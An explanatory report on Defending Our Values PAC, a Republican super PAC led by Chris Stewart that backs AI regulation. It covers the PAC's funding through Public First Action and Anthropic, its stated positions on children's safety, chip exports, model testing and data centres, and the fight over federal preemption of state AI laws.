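# Defending Our Values PAC's AI policy platform and its appeal to Republican voters

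## Who runs the PAC and who pays for it

Defending Our Values PAC is an American political committee that spends money to help elect Republicans who favour rules on artificial intelligence (AI). Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads it. The PAC registered with the Federal Election Commission (FEC) on 25 November 2025, according to Citation Needed, writer Molly White's project tracking technology money in politics. By 1 December 2026 it had spent $7.88 million supporting and opposing candidates in that year's midterm elections. Two networks of political groups fought those elections over how the United States should regulate AI. The PAC is the Republican arm of the network that wants stricter rules.

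The PAC is a super PAC, so it may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates. It may not give to candidates or coordinate with their campaigns, according to SiliconANGLE's *Silicon Valley AI leaders launch $100M Leading the Future super-PAC* (2025). Its advertisements are therefore independent expenditures, meaning spending that urges voters to elect or defeat a named candidate and is not coordinated with any campaign. A super PAC must name its donors to the FEC, but a 501(c)(4), a "social welfare" nonprofit that may do some political work, need not publish its donors. When a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, the public filing names the nonprofit, and the original donors usually can't be traced. Critics call this "dark money".

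### The network

Public First Action, a 501(c)(4), heads the network and has three super PACs. Stewart founded it with Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma. Defending Our Values supports Republicans, and Jobs and Democracy PAC, which Carson leads, supports Democrats. The third super PAC, Public First, is bipartisan and mostly passes money to the other two. Its *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026) shows that it paid out $4.42 million in the first half of 2026, of which $4.34 million went to other committees. Defending Our Values PAC's *Statement of Organization* (2026), a registration form from August, lists both of the other super PACs as affiliates. M'Liss Hadley is the treasurer of both Defending Our Values and Public First.

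The names are easy to confuse because press reports use "Public First" for the nonprofit, the bipartisan super PAC and the whole network, although only the super PAC has to disclose its donors. The nonprofit also campaigns in its own name. In July 2026 it announced a $15 million project to build conservative support for AI "safeguards", the network's general word for the AI rules it favours (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). That project is separate from the PAC and its accounts.

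### An answer to Leading the Future

Stewart and Carson set up the network in response to Leading the Future, a rival super PAC network that wants one national AI framework instead of differing state laws. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing. SiliconANGLE named its first backers as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the investors Ron Conway and Joe Lonsdale, and the AI company Perplexity. Andreessen Horowitz's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, gave $25 million each, and Brockman and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future's stated mission includes opposing policies that "stifle innovation" or "enable China to gain global AI superiority", as quoted in Michigan Public's *An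 AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

Estimates of Leading the Future's funds differ because some include its affiliated groups and others don't. The main committee had reported about $75 million in receipts to the FEC by the middle of 2026. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Leading the Future announced in April that it and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million. Like its rival, it has one arm for Republicans, American Mission, and one for Democrats, Think Big.

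Its method came from the cryptocurrency industry. Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, is also a spokesman for the crypto super PAC Fairshake (Fortune, 2025). According to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Fairshake built a large fund in 2024, used it to punish candidates who opposed the industry's preferred rules, and gave to friendly candidates in both parties. The advertisements need not mention the industry. The Substack writer danieleth, in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape*, says the usual ad praises or attacks a candidate on whatever voters care about most, such as healthcare or inflation. Politicians learn that opposing the donors hurts their election chances, whatever the public thinks of the donors' cause.

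The launch announcement of November 2025, quoted by Urwin in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, promised help for candidates who would stand up to "those who aim to buy their way out of sensible AI regulation". The founders planned to spend between $50 million and $100 million. danieleth argued that even $50 million could have a large effect, because the first dollars in a primary buy name recognition and later dollars buy less. danieleth also argued that money on both sides would make it easier for a candidate to side with the voters, most of whom favoured regulation. Stewart gave his own reason in a statement printed in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026), saying that government had failed to act on "other emerging technologies" and that with AI the country could not "afford to make the same missteps".

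### Chris Stewart

Stewart is an Air Force veteran and author who ran an energy and environment consulting firm and then represented Utah in the House for more than a decade. He resigned in 2023 to spend more time with his wife, who was ill. He traces his interest in AI to his seat on the House Intelligence Committee. In an interview with Deseret News, a Utah newspaper, he said that no one understood the importance of beating China in AI better than he did. He said he had also seen the risks when the committee helped approve Project Maven, a programme to bring AI into military intelligence.

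In January 2023, while still in Congress, he was also promoting a bill to make it illegal for social media platforms to give access to anyone under 16. Some of what he now asks of AI companies concerns children too.

His standing on the right rests partly on a third post. On 15 October 2025, six weeks before the PAC registered, the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, announced that Stewart would chair its new AI and Emerging Technology team. The team was to do research, bring experts together and advise lawmakers. His colleagues there included Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. In the institute's *AFPI Launches Artificial Intelligence Team* (2025), Stewart said that the team's approach "takes inspiration from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan". So Stewart, who asks Republican candidates to support AI rules, had just presented himself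 as a supporter of the administration's AI policy. The institute and the PAC are separate bodies, though, and neither is bound by the other's positions.

### The PAC's accounts

Defending Our Values PAC took in $8.41 million and spent $7.77 million up to 30 September 2026, and had $632,871 left in the bank, according to a tracker that the AI policy publication Transformer builds from FEC filings.

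| Source | Amount | Share of receipts |
|---|---|---|
| Public First Action (the nonprofit) | $7.94 million | 94% |
| Public First (the bipartisan super PAC) | $300,000 | 4% |
| Jan Leike, Anthropic | $100,000 | 1% |
| Four other individuals | $61,000 | under 1% |

Of the four smaller donors, one gave $50,000 and listed Meta's AI laboratory as his employer. Of the other three, one works at Anthropic, one works at Adobe and one is self-employed. The $300,000 from the super PAC Public First also came partly from the nonprofit, Public First Action. The super PAC took in $1.5 million in the first quarter of 2026, when it made the transfer, and $1 million of that came from the nonprofit, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*.

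The PAC has never held much money for long. It began 2026 with $23,571 and had received $5.33 million that year by 3 June, according to Defending Our Values PAC's *FEC Form 3X* (2026). It had about $1.3 million at the end of March and nearly $315,000 at the end of June, when Leading the Future's main committee held $31.5 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). This suggests that Public First Action keeps the reserves and sends the PAC money as races come along. If so, the amount the PAC could have spent depended on the nonprofit's bank balance, which Carson put at more than $50 million in April.

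### Anthropic's $40 million

Public First Action has one publicly known large donor, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic announced a $20 million gift on 12 February 2026, describing the nonprofit's work as educating the public about AI, promoting safeguards and keeping America ahead in AI (Anthropic, 2026). On 21 July it announced a second $20 million and said that Public First Action may not spend either gift on trying to sway elections for public office at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026). A spokesman for the network had already described the first gift in similar terms in CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). Some coverage missed the restriction, including a Deseret News report that described the February gift as money to elect lawmakers.

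The network's figures are at least consistent with the restriction. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic had given $20 million of that by then, so other donors had supplied about $60 million. The transfers to super PACs that appear in the filings total far less than $60 million. But the filings list only Public First Action as the giver, so outsiders cannot use them to check which donor's money went where. A restriction of this kind also doesn't separate the two budgets in practice, because if Anthropic pays for the education work, the nonprofit can save its unrestricted money for elections.

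Personal gifts from Anthropic's staff carry no such limit. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC, Public First, in May 2026, a donation that became public in July. Five other Anthropic employees gave that committee another $2.15 million in the same quarter as Amodei. None of this money appears to have reached the Republican side through Public First by the end of September. The bipartisan committee sent $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC that quarter, and its only recorded transfer to Defending Our Values, the $300,000, came before Amodei's donation. Anthropic employees have given $105,000 directly to Stewart's PAC, according to Transformer's *Anthropic*.

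### Who is behind the advertisements

The restriction answers one complaint but strengthens another, because if Anthropic's money cannot pay for election advertising, nearly all the money for the PAC's advertisements comes from people whose names the public does not know. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* made this argument after the first-quarter filings. By then the nonprofit had moved at least $5.5 million to its super PACs, none of it from Anthropic, and it was the only AI-related 501(c)(4) sending money to super PACs. The article described this as awkward for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The sum has since more than tripled. Defending Our Values had received $7.94 million by the end of September, and Jobs and Democracy PAC received nearly $10 million from the nonprofit in the second quarter.

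Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, citing a general policy. Its spokesman, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, instead said the group was giving voice to the public's wish for AI safeguards "in an election that anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley who had openly given $500,000 to one of the network's super PACs, told Transformer that the arrangement "seems pretty standard". It is common in Washington, but that does not help a Republican primary voter who wants to know who paid for a television advertisement. The network has not explained why its donors need anonymity.

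Leading the Future, the rival super PAC, has disclosed more about where its money comes from than the network has, which the network's supporters might not expect. It names its donors, so the public knows what Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave. Its record is not clean, though. It funds a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, although not as its main tool for elections. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) also summarizes a report by The Intercept that the super PAC routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog alleges breaks FEC disclosure rules. That allegation concerns where the money went, not who gave it.

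### Whether Anthropic is buying rules that suit it

Critics also accuse Anthropic of pushing policies that would benefit its business in the name of safety, Citation Needed reports. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) groups the company with its opponents. The Center, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter election-money laws, counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms. It objects to all of this money because, in its view, a few interested parties are deciding how the government will regulate them, and ordinary voters' concerns get lost whichever network wins.

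Anthropic addressed the point in February, when it wrote that good AI governance "means more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less" and that transparency rules should apply only to the developers of the most powerful models, to spare smaller firms the burden. Carson says the nonprofit has received money from employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X, as well as Anthropic.

The company's reply is true but incomplete. Anthropic builds frontier models, the most capable of their time, and the rules it supports would bind it, but it could still benefit from them. A firm that already tests its models and publishes the results would pay less to comply with a testing law than a competitor that does neither, and limits on chip sales to China, which Anthropic also supports, would hold back its Chinese rivals. Neither effect shows that commercial advantage is the motive or that the rules are bad,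 but because of them, Anthropic's willingness to be regulated is weak evidence that it has nothing to gain.

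## What the PAC and its founders ask of candidates

Defending Our Values PAC does not appear to have published a platform, and its August 2026 registration form lists two email addresses but no website. Readers have to infer what it wants from candidates from three sources: its parent group Public First Action, Stewart's interviews, and an unnamed person who described the PAC's plans to a reporter. These accounts overlap but do not fully agree, and candidates who receive the PAC's help have not necessarily agreed to any of the positions described.

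### The questionnaire

In February 2026, Public First Action began asking candidates for their positions on AI. It sent a questionnaire to people running for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*. The questionnaire covered transparency, child protection, effects on the workforce, national security risks, whistleblower protection, and how federal and state governments should divide AI regulation. The group told Axios that it wanted AI to become a standard campaign topic.

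The wording of the questions and the candidates' answers do not appear to be public, so it is hard to know which answers earn support. For example, a candidate worried about AI's effect on jobs might favour retraining, a tax on automation, or a law requiring employers to report layoffs caused by AI. Urwin mentions a Senate bill that would require businesses and government agencies to supply more data on AI's effects on their workforces. Public First Action's priorities, as Anthropic listed them, include nothing on jobs.

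The question on whistleblowers is easier to interpret. Transparency rules depend on what companies report about themselves, and often only an employee can tell that a report is false or incomplete. Legal protection for employees who speak up would make the other rules easier to enforce.

The PAC also interviews candidates. Stewart told Deseret News that Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah answered questions about AI legislation, like any other candidate, before the PAC endorsed her. Maloy was once chief legal counsel in Stewart's congressional office, so her endorsement is weak evidence of how demanding the interviews are.

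### Different lists for different audiences

At the launch in November 2025, Stewart called for "meaningful oversight of the most powerful technology ever created", in a release quoted by danieleth. In the same release, Carson spoke of "risks to our children, jobs, national security, and humanity". More specific lists followed in 2026.

When Anthropic announced its first donation in February, it set out Public First Action's priorities. In June, Stewart told Deseret News that his own three priorities were privacy, protecting children, and testing models before release. In July, a person familiar with the PAC's plans told Fox News that it had chosen two House candidates, Rhett Marques in Alabama and Scott Singer in Florida, because it expected them to take on Big Tech, strengthen online protections for children and families, and help the United States outpace China in AI. News Radio KOTA reprinted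 the story as *Two House races take center stage* (2026).

| Issue | Public First Action's questionnaire | Public First Action's priorities, as listed by Anthropic | Stewart | The PAC, through an unnamed source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Transparency | Yes | Yes, for frontier AI companies | Not among his three | Not mentioned |
| Testing before release | Not mentioned | Not listed | Yes | Not mentioned |
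| China | National security risks in general | Export controls on AI chips | Beating China | Outpacing China |
| Biological weapons and cyberattacks | National security risks in general | Targeted regulation | Not among his three | Not mentioned |
| Jobs | Yes | Not listed | "Defending American workers" | Not mentioned |
| Privacy | Not mentioned | Not listed | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Whistleblowers | Yes | Not listed | Not among his three | Not mentioned |

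The phrase about workers comes from a statement by Stewart in Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). He put children first in that statement too.

Some of the differences come from who was speaking. Anthropic was explaining its donation, and its list leans towards the risks that AI developers study, such as help with making biological weapons. The unnamed source was speaking to a conservative outlet about Republican primaries. That source is also the weakest evidence here. The same story described the Marques and Singer races as the PAC's first campaign investments, although the PAC had spent nearly $880,000 on Maloy the month before.

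Privacy is the vaguest item. Stewart named it first but did not say in that interview what law he wanted. The items on children, chips and testing are better defined, mostly because Congress already has bills on them.

### Children

Public First Action has made the clearest commitment on children. Its first advertisement, in Tennessee in February, supported Senator Marsha Blackburn's work on the Kids Online Safety Act. Neither Stewart nor the PAC seems to have taken a public position on the bill's details, which the House and Senate disagree about.

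Blackburn, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, first introduced the bill in 2022. It covers social media, online video games, messaging apps and video streaming services that minors are likely to use. Under the Senate version of May 2025, companies would have to give users under 17 the most protective settings by default, let them switch off personalised recommendations, and limit features that keep them online, such as autoplay. Parents would get tools to manage a child's account. The largest platforms would have to publish yearly reports based on independent audits.

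The central provision is a "duty of care". A platform would have to use reasonable care in designing its features to prevent and reduce listed harms to minors. These include eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, sexual exploitation, the sale of drugs, and some forms of depression and anxiety. A company could break the law without breaking any specific rule if it knew or should have known that a feature was hurting children and did not take reasonable steps. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, would enforce the duty.

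House Republicans left the duty out of the version they introduced in December 2025. Platforms would instead need "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against a shorter list of harms: threats of violence, sexual exploitation, drugs and similar products, and financial deception. The list omits eating disorders, suicide and compulsive use. A company could probably comply with the House version by writing and following sensible procedures, but under the Senate version regulators could also question the product's design. The House bill would also override state laws on the same subjects.

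Opponents of the duty of care, including civil liberties groups, argue that platforms afraid of lawsuits will remove lawful material on subjects such as sexuality or mental health. Supporters answer that the duty applies to design features and that the bill lets minors search for anything they choose. That answer is only partly convincing, because a recommendation system is a design feature but the material it recommends is speech. However, a law that covers only procedures would not cover the features parents complain about most. The Senate passed an earlier version of the bill 91 to 3 in July 2024, and the House never voted on it.

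Stewart's own 2023 bill would have banned under-16s from social media, whereas the Kids Online Safety Act would let children stay on it and regulate what the companies build.

The act is also an odd centrepiece for an AI campaign. It predates ChatGPT and was written for services on which people share material with one another, and it isn't clear that it would cover a chatbot used on its own. Other bills deal with chatbots directly. The GUARD Act, which Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions (chatbots that simulate friendship or romance) for anyone under 18. Companies would have to verify users' ages and remind them regularly that they are not talking to a person. A milder House proposal, the SAFE Bots Act, would let minors keep using chatbots but require companies to tell them they are talking to an AI and give them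 details of crisis services.

Public First Action's questionnaire covers "protecting kids", but its public description does not specify whether a candidate should support a ban or a warning. Stewart chairs the AI team at the America First Policy Institute. The institute's *America First AI Agenda* lists pornographic "AI companions" for children among the harms that unchecked AI could cause, and rejects "AI acceleration without any guardrails". This agenda is separate from the PAC's.

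### Chips for China

Public First Action supports what Anthropic's announcement calls "smart export controls on AI chips". The Commerce Department sets limits on the performance of chips that companies may sell freely, and a company that wants to sell a more powerful chip to a buyer in China must apply for a licence, which the department can refuse. The rules also cover chipmaking equipment and some goods made abroad with American technology. Chips are easier to control than software or ideas because advanced AI models need thousands of them and few companies can make them.

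The United States introduced its main controls on AI chip exports to China in October 2022. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then designed weaker chips for China that stayed within the limits. The Trump administration stopped sales of one of these, the H20, in April 2025, but allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing performance, to approved Chinese customers, with 25% going to the government. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule under which it would review licence applications for such sales case by case instead of refusing them by default. The rule required outside testing of the chips and capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

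Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska had tried to prevent this. Four days before Trump's announcement, he and Chris Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, introduced the SAFE Chips Act. For 30 months, the Commerce Department would have to refuse licences for any AI chip more powerful than those China could already buy, which would have ruled out the H200. After that, the department would have to brief Congress before relaxing the limits. The bill would also apply to Russia, Iran and North Korea.

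Supporters of chip sales to China, among them Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, argue that the sales keep China dependent on American technology. Developers who learn to write software for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch. They argue that if Nvidia leaves China, its customers there will buy from the Chinese technology company Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips until it competes with Nvidia around the world. Sales also bring in revenue that American firms can spend on research.

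Supporters of tighter controls reply that China intends to replace American chips whether or not it can buy them. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20 in 2025 even after Washington allowed it, which is evidence against the idea that sales create lasting dependence. Meanwhile, each imported chip can help train a model that competes with American ones or serves the Chinese military.

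Huang's argument is strong if Huawei and other Chinese firms can make enough good chips to supply the whole market, because American sales would then mostly take customers from them. Otherwise, American sales add to China's total computing power. Chinese manufacturers still lacked the most advanced chipmaking machines when Trump approved the H200, so the second case was closer to the truth. That will become less so as Chinese production improves, which may be why Ricketts and Coons proposed a 30-month freeze rather than a permanent ban.

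"Smart" export controls could mean either policy, since the administration also kept some limits. The PAC came closest to choosing when it supported Ricketts, whom Axios described as an advocate of restricting foreign adversaries' access to AI chips. It spent $262,625 on him, according to Transformer, less than on any other candidate it supported. A Republican who follows Ricketts has to oppose a decision Trump made himself, even though the demand sounds like ordinary Republican toughness on China.

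### Testing and transparency

Stewart wants developers to test models before release "so that we know what potential threats they have". He did not specify the tests, but the best guide is Public First Action's interest in biological weapons and cyberattacks. Testers could check whether a model gives useful help to someone trying to make a pathogen, or finds and exploits weaknesses in computer systems. The group separately wants transparency, its top issue according to Transformer. Companies building the most powerful models would have to show the public how they manage such risks, which they could do without letting anyone else examine the models.

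Stewart seems to want the government involved in the testing. He told Deseret News that he was encouraged by recent executive actions requesting early federal access to new models. Carson, speaking for Public First Action, told CNBC that "you can't just release them into the wild with no government concern". The federal government already has a small body for this work, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which has tested models under voluntary agreements with developers. But a developer can refuse a request, and an agreement to share a model early does not by itself let officials stop its release.

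The founders have not said whether officials should have that power, and this is their most important omission. Stewart's phrase "so that we know" describes a way of getting information. A law based on it might require a company to hand over its model and wait for the results, but still let the company decide whether to release it.

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, is stricter. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers of the most advanced systems from releasing them without taking part. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Public First Action ran advertisements for Hawley in July 2026, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*, which presented him as one of several conservatives who back AI regulation. The advertisements supported Hawley but did not amount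 to an endorsement of this bill.

The argument for a power to block release is that a warning may come too late. A company under commercial pressure can release a model despite a bad result, and once people have downloaded a model's files, nobody can recall them. But mandatory approval could delay harmless products, favour companies large enough to deal with regulators, and give officials a power they might use for political ends. Conservatives have particular reason to worry about political misuse. Stewart's preference for "reasonable guidelines" avoids that objection but doesn't settle what happens when a model fails its test.

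### Data centres

The PAC takes no side on AI data centres, according to a Deseret News report during Maloy's primary. Her opponent, Phil Lyman, complained that she had spoken in favour of them in a debate without mentioning the PAC's support for her. Utahns were then arguing over a huge data centre project in Box Elder County and its likely effects on energy supplies and the environment. Nate Blouin, a candidate in a neighbouring Democratic primary, wanted a moratorium on new AI infrastructure.

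danieleth had predicted this when the network launched, expecting it to leave fights over data centres and energy to Leading the Future and concentrate its money on fewer issues. Neutrality also lets the PAC support Republicans who welcome the investment and Republicans who oppose it. The cost is that, for many voters, a data centre is the part of the AI industry they can see from the road. A voter whose main complaint is the electricity bill or the water supply will find nothing about either in the network's known priorities.

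### Common ground with Leading the Future

The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. CNBC found that both accept some rules for AI and want to protect children online. Leading the Future supports the final version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the safety of advanced AI models. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul obtained changes that weakened reporting requirements and reduced penalties. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a Democrat who had helped lead the bill through the state assembly, largely because he had pushed for a stronger version.

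They differ most on preemption, which is when federal law overrides state laws. Public First Action opposes "federal efforts to freeze state progress" without adequate federal rules, according to a description quoted by KERA News (2026). But the group's Tennessee advertisement supported Blackburn's TRUMP America AI Act, which would put into law the president's call for a national framework.

Some Republicans are acceptable to both networks. Leading the Future committed $5 million to Representative Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, and in July Public First Action included him in its advertising for conservatives who back AI regulation. General support for "safeguards" therefore did not distinguish one network's candidates from the other's. A firm answer on the duty of care, the H200 or the power to block a release would have been a better test, but Public First Action's network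 has not publicly required one.

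## The dispute over federal preemption of state AI laws

Public First Action's position on preemption is conditional. It works with politicians who support a federal framework for AI and oppose overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", according to Anthropic's announcement of its first donation. Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) gave the condition as "a strong federal standard", which a federal law could meet while still being weaker than the state laws it replaced. Carson accepts preemption as part of a comprehensive federal law. Defending Our Values PAC does not appear to have published a position.

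Congress can override state laws in several ways. It can set a floor, which lets states go further, or a ceiling, which does not. It can also block state laws without replacing them. A Carnegie Endowment review of past technology laws (2025) found that Congress does not typically do that. According to the review, Congress has usually preempted state laws to keep a national industry from splitting up, to stop a few states from setting rules for everyone, or to use federal expertise, especially on national security. Supporters of preemption for AI make all three arguments.

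### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025, House Republicans added a moratorium on state AI laws to the reconciliation bill, the tax and spending package later called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. A reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so Republicans could pass it without Democratic votes. According to the text quoted by Lawfare, the moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy and for general laws that treated AI like any other technology. The House passed the bill by one vote.

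Senate rules require everything in a reconciliation bill to affect the federal budget, and a plain ban on state laws would not. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the moratorium to federal broadband grants. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. A later version applied the condition only to a new $500 million fund.

Republicans were divided over the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors asked Congress to drop it. Senator Blackburn also objected, partly because Tennessee had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a compromise that cut the moratorium to five years and exempted laws protecting children, artists and workers, according to *Senators Should Not Fall for Deceptive AI Moratorium 'Revision'* (2025) by Public Citizen, a consumer group. The group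 said the new language "fixes nothing". The exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and companies could have used that phrase to challenge many child safety laws in court.

Blackburn withdrew her support a day later. She said Congress should not block state protections until it had passed federal ones, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law. Public First Action later adopted nearly the same condition.

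Early on 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. Cruz and other supporters joined the majority once the compromise had collapsed, so the margin overstates the opposition. Still, a Republican Senate removed the provision from a bill that needed no Democratic votes to pass.

The moratorium clearly fails Public First Action's test, although the group did not exist at the time. The Institute for Law & AI called the moratorium "completely unprecedented" because it would have overridden a very broad range of state laws and "replaced it with nothing". The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, wanted federal minimum standards that states could exceed. Public First Action's condition is looser, since it would allow federal rules to bar states from going further if those rules were strong enough.

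### The defence bill and the executive order

Supporters of preemption tried again that November with the defence policy bill, to which members often attach unrelated measures because Congress passes one every year. President Trump called for a single federal AI standard, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, looked for a way to include preemption in the bill. Members of both parties objected, and in early December Scalise said that Republican leaders would look for another bill. Defending Our Values registered during this dispute.

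On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It contained five main instructions:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. It had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful answers.
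- The department was also to withhold some leftover broadband money from states with such laws, as far as federal law allowed. Other agencies were to consider similar conditions on their grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) was to consider a national disclosure standard that would override state ones. The FTC was to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws.
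- White House advisers were to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt conflicting state laws.

The order exempted child safety, data centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI only from the bill that the advisers were to draft. The exemptions did not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or the Commerce Department from listing one.

An executive order cannot void a state law. The Constitution puts federal law above state law, but Congress makes federal law, and a president can only direct how the executive branch uses its existing powers. A state AI law remains in force until Congress overrides it, a court strikes it down, or an agency issues a conflicting rule under powers that Congress gave it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group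 EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is too broad as a general rule, because valid agency regulations can override state law. It is more persuasive about AI, since no statute clearly gives the Federal Communications Commission authority over AI models.

The order's early results were modest. In June, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, reported that the Commerce Department had missed its deadline, which left the FCC unable to start its own work, and that the FTC's statement was more than two months late. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the Colorado AI Act, a law against discrimination by AI systems, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The foundation counted this as the task force's first win. States were increasingly passing AI laws despite the president's warning, according to ABC News'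 *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

The order also fails the network's test, because Congress did not enact it and it created no new safeguards. Public First Action opposes such federal efforts, according to Briefly's *Anthropic to donate $20m to US political group backing AI regulation*. Stewart's position is more awkward because the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which he had cited as an inspiration, also recommended federal action against state AI laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026).

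### The Utah bill

The White House had more influence in Utah, Stewart's home state, and did not need to go to court. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored a 2026 bill that would have required developers to disclose the risks of new AI models. The administration called the bill "unfixable" in a letter, and the bill died in the Utah Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Representative Maloy, whom the PAC later supported, acted as a go-between for Utah lawmakers and the White House.

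Stewart was "disappointed" by the president's move to prevent state rules, according to KSL's *The national AI policy showdown is being decided in Utah's backyard*. He welcomed the administration's requests for early access to models, so he apparently objects to stopping the states rather than to federal involvement in general.

The episode suggests that presidential pressure works best on Republican legislatures. California and New York, both run by Democrats, have laws on frontier models, and a disapproving letter from Trump would do their legislators little political harm. In Utah, such a letter could threaten a legislator's career, although Fiefia went on to oust a sitting state senator, Dan McCay. The PAC is trying to elect Republicans, so its candidates are the most exposed to this pressure.

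In September 2026, while Trump was calling concerns about AI a "HOAX", Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, called on Congress to create a national framework with mandatory safety reports and protection for whistleblowers (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). Cox's proposal shows that a Republican can want strong AI rules without insisting that states write them.

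### The conservative arguments

Conservatives who oppose preemption start from states' rights. Republicans usually argue that states should govern themselves unless Washington has a good reason to step in, and many see no reason to make an exception for technology companies they distrust. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, has publicly attacked the White House over blocking state AI laws. Opponents also make a more practical argument about families. Congress has debated children's online safety for years without passing the main bill, so a ban on state action could leave parents with no new protection. Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser, called the moratorium "AI amnesty", a phrase that Blackburn also uses.

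Conservatives who favour preemption answer that a developer usually sells the same AI model in every state, so it may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere. That could let Democrats in California or Colorado decide what people in Texas may use. The White House adds that a "fragmented patchwork" of rules would hurt American competitiveness, and many Republicans see competitiveness mainly as a matter of beating China.

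*Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, makes a more moderate case. Its signatories argue that differing state laws put small companies at a disadvantage. They want temporary preemption, which would give Congress time to write a national law while existing laws continued to apply.

The patchwork argument is fairly strong for rules on how companies build models, because a developer cannot easily train a separate model for each state. It is weaker for rules on how companies offer chatbots to children, because companies can change age limits and settings by location. The concern about small companies also applies more to some laws than to others. Colorado's act covers many ordinary businesses that use AI, but California's frontier law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more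 than $500 million in annual revenue. Supporters of preemption have not shown that disclosure rules for companies of that size would slow the United States in its race with China.

A temporary ban on state AI laws would also give companies less reason to accept a federal law. They now stand to gain from one because it would free them from differing state laws. If Congress removed those laws first, companies could lobby to extend the ban instead.

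### Blackburn's federal rulebook

Blackburn tried to satisfy both groups of conservatives with the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which she outlined in December 2025, eight days after the executive order. She rejected "AI amnesty" but also criticised the "patchwork of state laws" (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). She proposed a single federal rulebook that included the Kids Online Safety Act, a duty of care for AI developers and quarterly reports on jobs lost to AI.

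Under the outline, federal law would have replaced state laws on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks, according to National Law Review's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* (2026). State laws that applied to everyone, such as those on fraud, would have remained in force. In return, frontier developers would have had to follow federal protocols for catastrophic risks, report to the Department of Homeland Security and take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy.

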